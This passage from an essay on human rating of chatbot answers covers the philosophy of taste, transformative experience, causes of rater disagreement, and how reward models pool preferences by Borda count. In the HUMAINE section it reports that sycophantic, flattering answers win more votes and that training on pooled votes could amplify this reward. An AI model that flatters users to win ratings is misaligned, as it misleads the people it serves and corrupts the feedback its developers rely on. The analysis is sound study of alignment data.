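If looking at a picture of something can be enough to judge its value, imagining it might be too. Hopkins notes that people often decide how to decorate a room, or which clothes to wear together, by imagining the result. But he doubts that people respond to an imagined thing as they do to a real one, because the feeling is often part of what they imagine. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that we can learn nothing from a mental image, since it contains only what we put into it.

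Nanay replies that this is true of deliberate imagining but not of all mental imagery. A person who hears about portobello mushroom ice cream gets a hint of the taste without trying, and it may surprise her. Nanay thinks she can then make a legitimate judgement about the ice cream. Similarly, someone who looks at a box of chocolates may realise that wrapping it will take more paper than he had assumed.

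However, imagery can surprise people and still be wrong. Nanay allows that the wrapping paper may turn out too small for the chocolates. The person wrapping them will find out when he tries, but the person who winced at the thought of mushroom ice cream may never taste it and learn whether she was right. Her imagery probably deserves some trust, because she has eaten mushrooms and ice cream before. She would have less experience to draw on if she imagined a flavour unlike any she knew.

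### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Wollheim was right that people can judge conduct they have not witnessed, but philosophers disagree about whether people should take moral beliefs on trust. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses Sam, who defers to a friend on a moral matter. This can seem strange in a way that asking for the shortest way to a lake would not. Sliwa, who defends moral testimony, discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong.

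Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with relying on other people's word about moral questions. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Hills also considers the view that people should seek *moral understanding*, which involves seeing why something is wrong, and use it to reach their own judgements. Hopkins has similarly argued that Eleanor may well gain knowledge from her friend but ought to grasp the reasons for herself.

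*Testimony and Moral Understanding*, a 2013 blog post, grants that testimony provides only knowledge and that understanding is better, but sensibly replies that this doesn't mean people should ignore reliable testimony. If Eleanor is ordering dinner tonight and has good reason to trust her friend, she should skip the steak now and work out the argument later. Harman's *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019) likewise holds that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony.

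Eleanor's friend can also give her the reasons by describing how farm animals live, and she can then reach her own view without visiting a farm. A critic cannot convey the grace of a line by describing it. So first-hand experience is less necessary in ethics than in art, and there is less harm in a rater relying on what others say. Raters already do this when they mark an answer as harmful because the company's guidelines list it as harmful. The company gets consistent labels, but it doesn't learn whether the raters agree with its guidelines.

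Some moral questions depend on what an experience is like. For example, whether a cheerful remark to a woman whose husband has just died is cruel depends partly on how it feels to hear it then.

### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people can only learn what it is like by having it. Tasting Vegemite, an Australian spread, for the first time is an example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing the preferences they care about most. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually both.

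This causes trouble for anyone who tries to decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like. On the standard account of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected value of an act} = \sum_i p_i\, v_i$$

People often don't know the probabilities, and decision theorists have rules for that, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul argues that a childless person doesn't know the *values* of the outcomes, and that these rules can't be applied without them. Labelling the outcomes "wonderful" and "miserable" doesn't help, because she would also need to know how wonderful and how miserable they are.

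Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that 70% of parents find parenthood wonderful and 30% find it miserable, and that staying childless counts as zero. If wonderful is worth 10 and miserable −10, the expected value of having a child is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4$$

If the misery is three times as bad, it is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-30) = -2$$

A survey could supply the percentages, but Paul would say that a person who has never had a child has no rational basis for choosing between values of −10 and −30. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child based on what it would be like for them.

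Judging an experience in advance is also difficult because the experience may change a person's preferences. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul considers someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Her gut feeling is that it would be disgusting, while the vampires all tell her it is wonderful. They know more than she does, but they also have a vampire's tastes. She has to decide whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she would acquire.

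In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) objects that people can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Harman imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing new experience, is glad to have had it, and seems to live a more fulfilling life afterwards. It would be rational to open the box, even with no idea what is inside. Harman also denies that parenthood is such a mystery. Before having a child, Harman had helped look after a much younger sister, had watched a close friend become a mother, and had loved the friend's baby.

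Paul has answered both points, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Paul's first reply is that Harman's earlier experiences may have been close enough to parenthood that becoming a parent was no longer transformative. The second is that someone who opens the box because others recommend it is not choosing based on what it will be like for her. Paul thinks people should make such personal decisions *authentically*, which requires them to assign the values themselves.

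The appeal to authenticity has some force when people are choosing how to live, but much less when they are rating advice, so Harman's objection succeeds there. Someone rating advice about whether to have a child needs to know whether the advice is good for somebody else. If she can learn that from parents, it hardly matters that she did not work it out for herself.

A harder problem is that parents' testimony is less convincing than testimony about the box, because everyone who opened the box agrees and parents differ. The Encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know which group she belongs to cannot simply assume her own chance is one half.

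Parents' reports may also be biased. Harman observes that a mother can reasonably be glad she had her child, because she loves him, even if her life would have gone better without children. If someone asks her whether parenthood is worthwhile, she may instead answer whether she would wish her son away. Harman thinks people can often find out which question she answered by asking her to explain, but they can't do this if all they have is her rating on a five-point scale.

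Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are a special case, though it would be less reassuring if people predicted both badly.

### What a rater has and has not experienced

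A rater comparing two poems may misread them, but everything she needs to judge them is on the screen. Suppose instead that a woman tells a chatbot that her husband died two weeks ago and asks what to do with his clothes. One reply suggests sorting them this weekend and lists charities that collect. The other suggests leaving the wardrobe shut until she wants to open it. From the text, the rater can tell which reply is clearer and which is kinder in tone. But she was asked which is more helpful, and that depends on what it is like to open the wardrobe after such a loss, which she can't learn from the replies.

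According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can predict what the death of someone close will feel like, even when they expect it. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, extend Paul's idea to such unwelcome changes, which they trace to people's vulnerability and dependence on one another. They also argue that many transformative experiences happen gradually. A man who nurses his wife through a long illness may change well before she dies, and by the time he asks a chatbot for advice, his situation may be very different from anything the rater has experienced.

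Hiring bereaved raters would help, but each has experienced only their own loss. A widow who was relieved to clear out her husband's wardrobe may recommend it to people who would find it unbearable. Paul argues that babysitting is too unlike parenthood to show what parenthood is like. By the same standard, losing a husband at eighty may be a poor guide to losing one at thirty. A panel of people with different losses would be better than one person, and a developer could ask them what had helped and why.

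Hindsight ratings are less useful here than they were for the shoppers, who wanted the same television before and after. Suppose one chatbot encourages a woman to have a child, another encourages her twin to stay childless, and each follows the advice. Ten years later, the mother loves her daughter and the twin loves the life she has built, so each may give her chatbot five stars. Harman notes that people can be glad to have become who they are even if another life would have been better for them, so neither rating shows which advice was better.

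Researchers can find out how much experience matters for a particular kind of advice without settling these philosophical disputes. For example, they could have bereaved and non-bereaved people of similar ages and backgrounds rate the same replies. A developer could stop worrying about this gap if the two groups gave similar ratings. If the ratings differed, the developer could learn from the bereaved raters' reasons what the others had missed.

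### Language models as true judges

A rater who lacks an experience can still read about it, and a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. One suggestion is that language models therefore meet Hume's criteria for a true judge better than people do, because they can compare each work with more others than a person could, detect slight patterns of diction and rhythm, and have no friends or rivals among the authors.

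The claim about comparison is the strongest. The claim about prejudice is doubtful, because Hume's judge must also set aside the prejudices of their own period, and a model learns from what people wrote in particular periods. A model trained on everything written about painting up to 1850, before Longhi helped to revive Caravaggio's reputation, would have learned to rate Caravaggio poorly. A model that could also process the paintings might have picked out the same qualities as Longhi, but it would have needed some reason to count them as merits when the writers it learned from did not.

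For Hume, the reason for a verdict is the pleasure the judge feels. On this view, if a language model feels nothing, it has no verdict of its own, however much it detects. Whether language models have any experiences is an open question, and the breadth of their training doesn't settle it.

Defenders can reply that a model has learned from centuries of writing in which people recorded which poems moved them and quoted the ones they loved. This is a good reason to think a model's ratings could be accurate, but it does not make the model a judge, just as a well-run poll can show which poem critics prefer without being a critic itself. Sauchelli's argument about solemnity suggests a similar conclusion. A model without experience would be in Mary's position, knowing every fact about elegance except what it is like to experience it.

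Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has never seen color, could still sort red paint from green with an instrument that measured wavelengths. Similarly, a model might sort good poems from bad without enjoying any of them. Researchers could test this by giving it unpublished poems, so that it could not rely on their reputation, and comparing its ratings with those of experienced readers who had known the poems for a year.

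The same test would work for the advice about the wardrobe. A model trained on thousands of accounts by widows might predict widows' ratings of it better than a 22-year-old rater who has never been to a funeral. The developer would have to ask some widows to rate the advice to find out, and ask again whenever the advice concerned a kind of loss that few people had written about.

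## Why raters disagree

Two raters with the same experience can still choose different answers. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother £2,000. In one reply, which is two sentences long, the chatbot tells her to lend only what she can afford to lose. The other reply is a page long and includes a draft agreement with monthly repayments. One rater, Ana, picks the short reply, and the other, Ben, picks the long one.

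Two raters, Ana and Ben, compare replies to someone whose brother has asked for a loan. Ben prefers the more detailed reply, which recommends a written contract, and Ana prefers the other. Ben may have clicked on the wrong reply or taken "more helpful" to mean "more detailed". He may have pictured a brother who never repays his debts, while Ana pictured a reliable one. He may just like thorough answers, or he may know how hard it is to recover a loan agreed by word of mouth. Or Ana may think it wrong to make family sign contracts, while Ben does not. A developer could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether Ana and Ben still disagree.

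| Cause | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater switches on seeing the pair again | Drop the rating, shorten the sessions |
| Different readings of the question | They agree once the developer defines "helpful" | Rewrite the question |
| Different circumstances in mind | They agree once they know who is asking and why | Describe the user, or train the chatbot to ask |
| Different knowledge | They agree once both have the same facts | Check facts, hire raters who know the subject |
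| Different taste | They still disagree, but neither minds other people getting the other reply | Let users choose the style |
| Different values | They still disagree, and at least one thinks nobody should get the other reply | Record both views and decide openly which to follow |

Taste and values are the hardest causes to tell apart, because no extra information settles either kind of dispute. The test in the table relies on the difference between liking something and thinking it is right. Ben has no reason to want Ana to read long answers just because he likes them, but if Ana thinks that contracts insult a family, she will object to a chatbot recommending them to anyone. One disagreement can also have several causes.

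### Long answers, vague requests and mistakes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disputes where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair.

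| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Of the two answers, one described the software's strengths in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt, ready for input. Raters could reasonably disagree about what the user wanted.

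Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. A rater who skimmed a long answer and missed its best point would look like someone who prefers short answers. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how the disputed answers differed than to why raters chose them.

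*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the appeal of longer answers as a source of error and recommends a common remedy, evaluations that control for length. This would help if everyone overrated long answers. But if some users want 50 words about gold and silver necklaces and others want 350, correcting the average does not resolve their disagreement.

Differences in knowledge can cause less disagreement than one might expect. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared highly educated, specially trained annotators with members of the general public on 209 pairs of answers, on subjects such as logic and mathematics. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the rest, one group preferred one answer and the other called it a tie. Trained and untrained readers of fiction disagreed much more, favouring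 opposite sides when they compared human writing with prompted AI writing.

### Predicting which answer a person will choose

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, runs a continuing study called HUMAINE in which members of the public compare chatbots. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and United States, who compared 51 models and cast 50,769 votes that named a winner. Participants talk to two unnamed models about a subject they choose. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the procedure in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which reports on an earlier round with 28 models. Each message goes to both models at once, and a conversation has at least three turns. Participants then compare the models on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, and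 pick an overall winner or a tie.

Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversation. Its best programs used features such as length, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model, and were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Having a language model read both answers and make its own prediction changed accuracy by about a point. In some runs, the model was also given the rater's past reasoning. Prolific also had a model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into new features, which sounded convincing but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The programs did well when one answer was clearly better, and most of their errors were on close pairs.

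Prolific finds support for a natural limit in a separate analysis, where a single factor, roughly how much the rater liked one model overall, accounted for 65% of the variation across the five questions. Prolific thinks the closeness to 66% is probably no coincidence. But the 65% measures how closely a person's five answers go together, while the 66% is how often a program guesses one of them correctly. The two need not be equal, so their closeness is weak evidence.

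The other 34% could be stable taste that the programs failed to detect, or wavering that nobody could predict. Having the same people judge the same conversations twice would decide this, but Prolific acknowledges that it has not run that study. If people repeated 80% of their choices without relying on memory, a perfect predictor could get at least 80% right, so the programs would be missing some stable taste. If people repeated only 55%, as they would if everyone leaned towards one answer and picked it 66% of the time, no predictor could do much better than 66%.

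### Habits of judging

Knowing who the rater was hardly helped predict which model would win, but it did help predict how the rater would decide. Prolific sorted votes by how the answers to the four specific questions related to the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the answers favored the chosen model. In 41%, one or two answers favored it and the others were ties. In the remaining 17%, the rater chose a model they had marked as worse in some respect, such as a friendlier model that had done less of the task.

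A finer sorting gave about 15 patterns. People tended to repeat their patterns, but not consistently. Among the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, someone who had shown a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely to show it again as expected by chance. If a pattern makes up 10% of all votes, this means it would appear in roughly 27% of that person's other votes.

Uniform votes may also be weaker evidence of judgement than Prolific hopes. Someone in a hurry can click the same model for all five questions and look like someone who regularly finds one model better in every way. Prolific now plans to give participants psychological questionnaires and see whether the results predict these voting habits. It could also check whether the people with the most uniform votes finish fastest.

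### Small effects on people and larger effects on rankings

In Prolific's report, age, country, education and ethnicity revealed very little about how an individual judges. Their association with patterns of judging, measured by Cramér's V, was about 0.05 on a scale from zero (no association) to one (perfect association). The report's summary puts their share of the variation at about 1%, but that figure describes how much people wrote in their optional comments.

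The same report found clear differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three or four places higher in the United States on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in the United Kingdom. Both findings can be true. Imagine two equally large groups choosing between models A and B, with 55% of the first group and 45% of the second choosing A. Since the overall vote is even, the share of the variation in choices that group membership explains is

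$$(0.55 - 0.45)^2 = 0.01$$

or 1%. Someone who knows a rater's group will guess that rater's choice correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%, which is hardly useful. But A beats B in the first group and loses to it in the second. With thousands of voters, individual variation averages out and the ten-point gap remains. Models in the middle of a ranking are often nearly level, so a much smaller gap can move one of them several places.

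In the earlier round, Petrova and colleagues found the largest differences between age groups. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Such differences would matter to a company building a chatbot for pensioners, even though age is a poor guide to what any one pensioner will choose.

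### Preference, taste and flattery

Prolific separates *preference*, which it defines as a choice treated as data, from *taste*, which it defines, much as Hume did, as the ability to tell that an answer is good and not merely liked. To test whether the public shows taste, it had language models score each side of a conversation for effectiveness, length and flattery. It counted a "taste win" when the more effective side won without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when a less effective side won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1.

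Most votes seem to be decided by neither taste nor surface appeal. In mid-2025, surface appeal decided 6.6% of contests, and taste decided about 10 percentage points more. If both figures are shares of all votes, taste decided about 17%, and the two together decided less than a quarter. In 2026, taste's lead fell to about 6 points, while the share decided by surface appeal rose towards 9%. On the same assumption, the ratio of taste wins to surface wins fell to about 1.7 to 1. Prolific suggests that as models become equally capable, small differences in charm decide more contests.

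*Sycophancy*, meaning agreement or praise that the content doesn't deserve, wins votes. The table shows how the odds of winning change when one side scores a standard deviation higher on a quality than the other. The last column adjusts for each model's overall strength.

| Quality | All votes pooled | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
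| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Between otherwise even answers, an odds ratio of 1.33 means that the more flattering one wins 57% of the time, and 1.12 means 53%. Prolific concludes that training on pooled votes would exaggerate the reward for flattery. It attributes the excess to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but the odds ratios imply that the more flattering models tended to be the stronger ones. Weak models lose more often, so if they had flattered more, pooling the votes would make flattery look less rewarding than it is.

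The smaller figure, 1.12, may be too low. If a model is popular partly because it flatters people, adjusting for its popularity removes some of the real reward for flattery. Either way, the figure is above one, and training can amplify even a small reward. Prolific also points out that a leaderboard would not reveal the problem if every model became more flattering together, because it only compares models with one another. So far the company sees no sign that newer models are more sycophantic.

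Language models score the answers for effectiveness and flattery, and they may share weaknesses with the public. If the scoring model favors a confident tone, it will rate a confident but empty answer as effective, and the result will count as a taste win. People who know the subject could check a sample of the scores.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in the distinction. Its sales page *For gaps that automation can't fix* advertises more than 300,000 participants and offers "real arbiters of taste" to companies that want to know whether an output is good or just liked. Another Prolific page, *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human*, warns that pooled choices between two answers reward confidence and length. HUMAINE supports the warning about confidence, since answers that hedged appropriately did slightly worse, but it found that longer answers lose a little more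 often than they win. Prolific had little commercial reason to publicize the finding about length, which is some reason to believe it.

### Culture and politics

Other studies have found larger differences between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. An AI model without safety filters wrote the answers, so many of them were likely to offend someone. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

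These percentages appear to be changes in odds, so the differences in probability would be smaller. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity, a man's chance would be about 45%. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a white participant would correspond to about 59% for a Black participant. Members of the same group also often disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group. So although these effects look larger than HUMAINE's, they also leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

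HUMAINE may understate differences in values because its participants had too narrow a range of answers to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected two of the answers to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and a third to balance them. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reason and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants.

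A rater who wants a bereaved friend to hear about faith can't show that preference by choosing between two secular replies. When sets of four answers were produced in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer that leaned towards tradition. The share rose to 60% when Zhang, Milli and colleagues told a model to write four answers representing diverse values. HUMAINE's participants compared whatever answers two models gave, so their agreement partly reflects how similar the models are. Demographics are still not a good predictor, because most of the variation emphasised in the five-country study is between people in the same country.

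In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ratings, then measured how much the predictions improved when the model also had information about the rater. Demographic details helped little for hate speech or toxicity, but they helped a lot for opinions on American political issues, mainly because they included party affiliation. The rater's earlier ratings generally helped most, followed by a short description of the rater's values that another model had written from those ratings. A developer who wants to know why someone disagrees will therefore usually learn more from twenty of that person's past ratings than from their age and ethnicity.

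Even on political subjects, people will often listen to a source from the other side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that used either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Both kinds of chatbot changed trust in the headlines, whatever the participant's politics. The chatbot's leaning mattered only when the headline was far from the participant's views. A true headline of that kind gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed to come from the other side.

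Culture can matter in the same limited way. In *Lessons Without Borders* (2026), readers in 14 languages compared possible morals for stories. Culture influenced their choices, but less than whether the moral fitted the story. These studies suggest that HUMAINE's result holds for the everyday conversations it collected. The result is a poor guide to disputes about religion, gender or public policy, and HUMAINE's latest report does not list politics among the characteristics it tested.

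### Should developers keep the disagreement?

Researchers usually collapse several people's ratings of an item into one label. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue against this in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They distinguish errors, where someone gives a label for a bad reason such as a misread instruction, from *human label variation*, where people legitimately see the item differently. Researchers first treated all such variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model. Xu and colleagues want them to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values.

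There is a strong reason to keep disagreement as information: a developer who stores Ana's and Ben's ratings separately can still take a majority vote later, but can't recover the minority's ratings from the majority result alone. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing each person's ratings, recruiting raters who reflect the population the system will serve, and collecting scores and written reasons as well as choices. Where a system must give a single answer, they suggest following courts, which issue one ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

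There is some evidence that models benefit too. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority votes. But it also gave them about three times as many training examples (5,475 instead of 1,761), which may explain part of the gain.

The claim that variation is an end in itself is harder to defend when it covers every kind of disagreement. If two raters differ about a drug dose because one of them doesn't know the safe limit, nobody gains from preserving the difference. A taste for short answers is worth accommodating because a person has it, and would be just as worth accommodating if everyone shared it. The end in itself seems to be giving weight to people's considered views, so a developer has reason to keep disagreements about values and resolve those about facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice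 to tell variation from error.

### Answers that more than one side could accept

Some disagreement arises because raters have to choose one answer when more than one is acceptable. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah and Sarawak to form Malaysia. A rater who has to pick one date will reject the other, even if she considers both acceptable.

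In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. For each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as religion and the use of Malay at work, three participants judged three answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would drop other answers that a majority also accepted.

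The 79% sounds like a discovery about shared ground, but it follows almost automatically from how often people said yes. They accepted 65% of all answers. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, the chance that at least two of three people accept a given answer would be

$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

and the chance that at least two of the three answers pass this test would be

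$$3(0.72)^2(0.28) + (0.72)^3 \approx 0.81$$

Random approval would produce about the same result as Chua and colleagues found. They also assigned people to prompts without regard to ethnicity or region, so their study cannot show that opposing groups accepted the same answer. It does show that people often find several answers acceptable, since participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases.

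A forced choice can hide whether raters would also accept the reply they didn't choose. Ana and Ben chose different replies about the loan, but nobody asked either of them whether the other reply would have been acceptable. Suppose six raters in ten slightly prefer reply X to reply Y, and the other four find X unacceptable. X wins six to four, even if all ten would accept Y. To find replies like Y, a developer could recruit raters from each side of a dispute and look for replies that most people on both sides accept.

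## What happens when ratings are pooled into one score

A developer can look for replies that both sides accept only if the data show that there are two sides. A single reward model gives each reply one score, regardless of who rated it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each output by how often it beats the alternatives, averaged over all of them.

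### Three poems and two groups of readers

Suppose a developer has two goldfish poems, the couplets (A) and the poem with the joke (B), and adds a third (C), which is unrhymed and hard to follow. The 60% of raters who have read little poetry rank A over B over C, while the 40% who have read a lot rank B over C over A. The developer has raters compare each of the three pairs equally often.

- A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, which averages 60%.
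- B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%.
- C wins 40% against A and none against B, which averages 20%.

B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Most also prefer A to C, so A would beat either one in a two-way vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

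To see why the reward model ends up here, recall that the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted share of choices. No three scores predict all three results correctly, so the fitting procedure has to spread the error. With *n* items and all pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each item *y*,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_y-s_z)}} = \text{the share of its comparisons that } y \text{ won}$$

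The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that the scores predict *y* will win. Items with higher scores have higher predicted shares, so the scores must rank items in the same order as their actual shares. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

For the three poems, the best fit puts B about 0.3 above A, and A about 1.2 above C.

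| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores match each poem's average, but their prediction for every comparison is off by about 18 percentage points. For A against B, they also predict the wrong winner.

If the developer now removes C, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and scores highest, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A poem's score therefore depends on which other poems are included. Neither group ranks the poems B, A, C. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. Hume might have been glad to see B, the experienced readers' favourite, come first when C was included, but the scores would have been the same if the 60% had been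 the experienced readers.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any output any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context only adds random noise, of the same kind for every output, the scores rank outputs by how much people like them on average. The ranking can be wrong when some outputs divide people more than others, as A does here.

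### A compromise that depends on the alternatives

One argument for B is that every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics object that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer may accept this if the goal is a chatbot that few people dislike, but not if the goal is memorable poems.

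But some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, and they may not get the compromise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step replaces Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win. A wins two such votes, B one and C none, so A now ranks first on the same ratings.

Near-copies can also change the result. Suppose the language model that writes the candidates produces three more sets of couplets that raters can't tell apart from A. A now wins 54% of its comparisons and B 52%, so A overtakes B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data may depend more on the model than on anyone's preferences. One remedy, by Ariel Procaccia and others, gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but it requires someone to choose how to measure similarity.

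Raters could exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the less experienced 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport. A contractor who sees isolated pairs and knows nothing about the other raters could hardly plan this, but an organised group of users could. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences and ignores everyone else's on that occasion.

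Training can then enlarge a small gap in scores. In the simplest mathematical model of RLHF, the trained system's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $e^{k s}$, where *s* is the score and *k* measures how hard the developer trains. If the system was equally likely to write A and B at first, and *k* is 10, the gap of 0.3 makes B about 20 times as likely as A. The less experienced raters, who are the majority, would rarely see the answer they prefer.

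### What the score leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how pooling loses the *intensity* of people's preferences with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their ratings to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who can't afford college without the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gave great weight to intensity could end up serving whoever held the most extreme views.

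The score also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose the experienced readers put A last because it copies most of its lines from a published poem. Many of the other raters would change their choice if they knew. The reward model receives only the fact that 40% chose against A, which would be the same if they had done so because they disliked rhyme.

A single pooled score leaves out which group made which choice, so a developer who later decides that a chatbot is mainly for beginners can't adjust the scores without going back to the individual ratings.

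Some of this information would be easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, under certain assumptions about what shapes those preferences. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she prefers one answer.

### Arrow's theorem

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by finding a better voting rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that one might expect of any method for combining people's rankings into a group ranking:

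- The method works whatever coherent rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all four, except in very simple cases. With only two options, for instance, majority vote satisfies them.

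The fourth condition matters most for reward models, because adding or removing C changed how A compared with B. Some economists think the condition is too strict, and the poems illustrate why. Experienced readers ranked C between B and A, while the others ranked A directly above B. This is some evidence that the experienced readers felt more strongly about the choice between A and B, and Borda count uses that evidence. But the evidence depends on which alternatives are included. If C were a near-copy of B, a developer could learn nothing about strength of feeling from its place between B and A.

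Borda count satisfies the second condition, but a real reward model can violate it because it scores every output with the same set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for models that add up weighted features of an answer. Roughly, if detailed answers win most comparisons, such a model may learn to reward detail and then score the more detailed answer higher even in a pair where everyone preferred the plainer one. The proof shows only that such cases exist. It is a poor guide to how often large reward models make this mistake, because they are far more flexible than the models in the proof.

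Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only people's rankings to produce one ranking for everybody. Developers can avoid it by measuring how strongly people prefer one answer to another, though they would then need a scale for comparing strength of preference between people. They can also avoid it by giving different people different answers.

### How much the average user can lose

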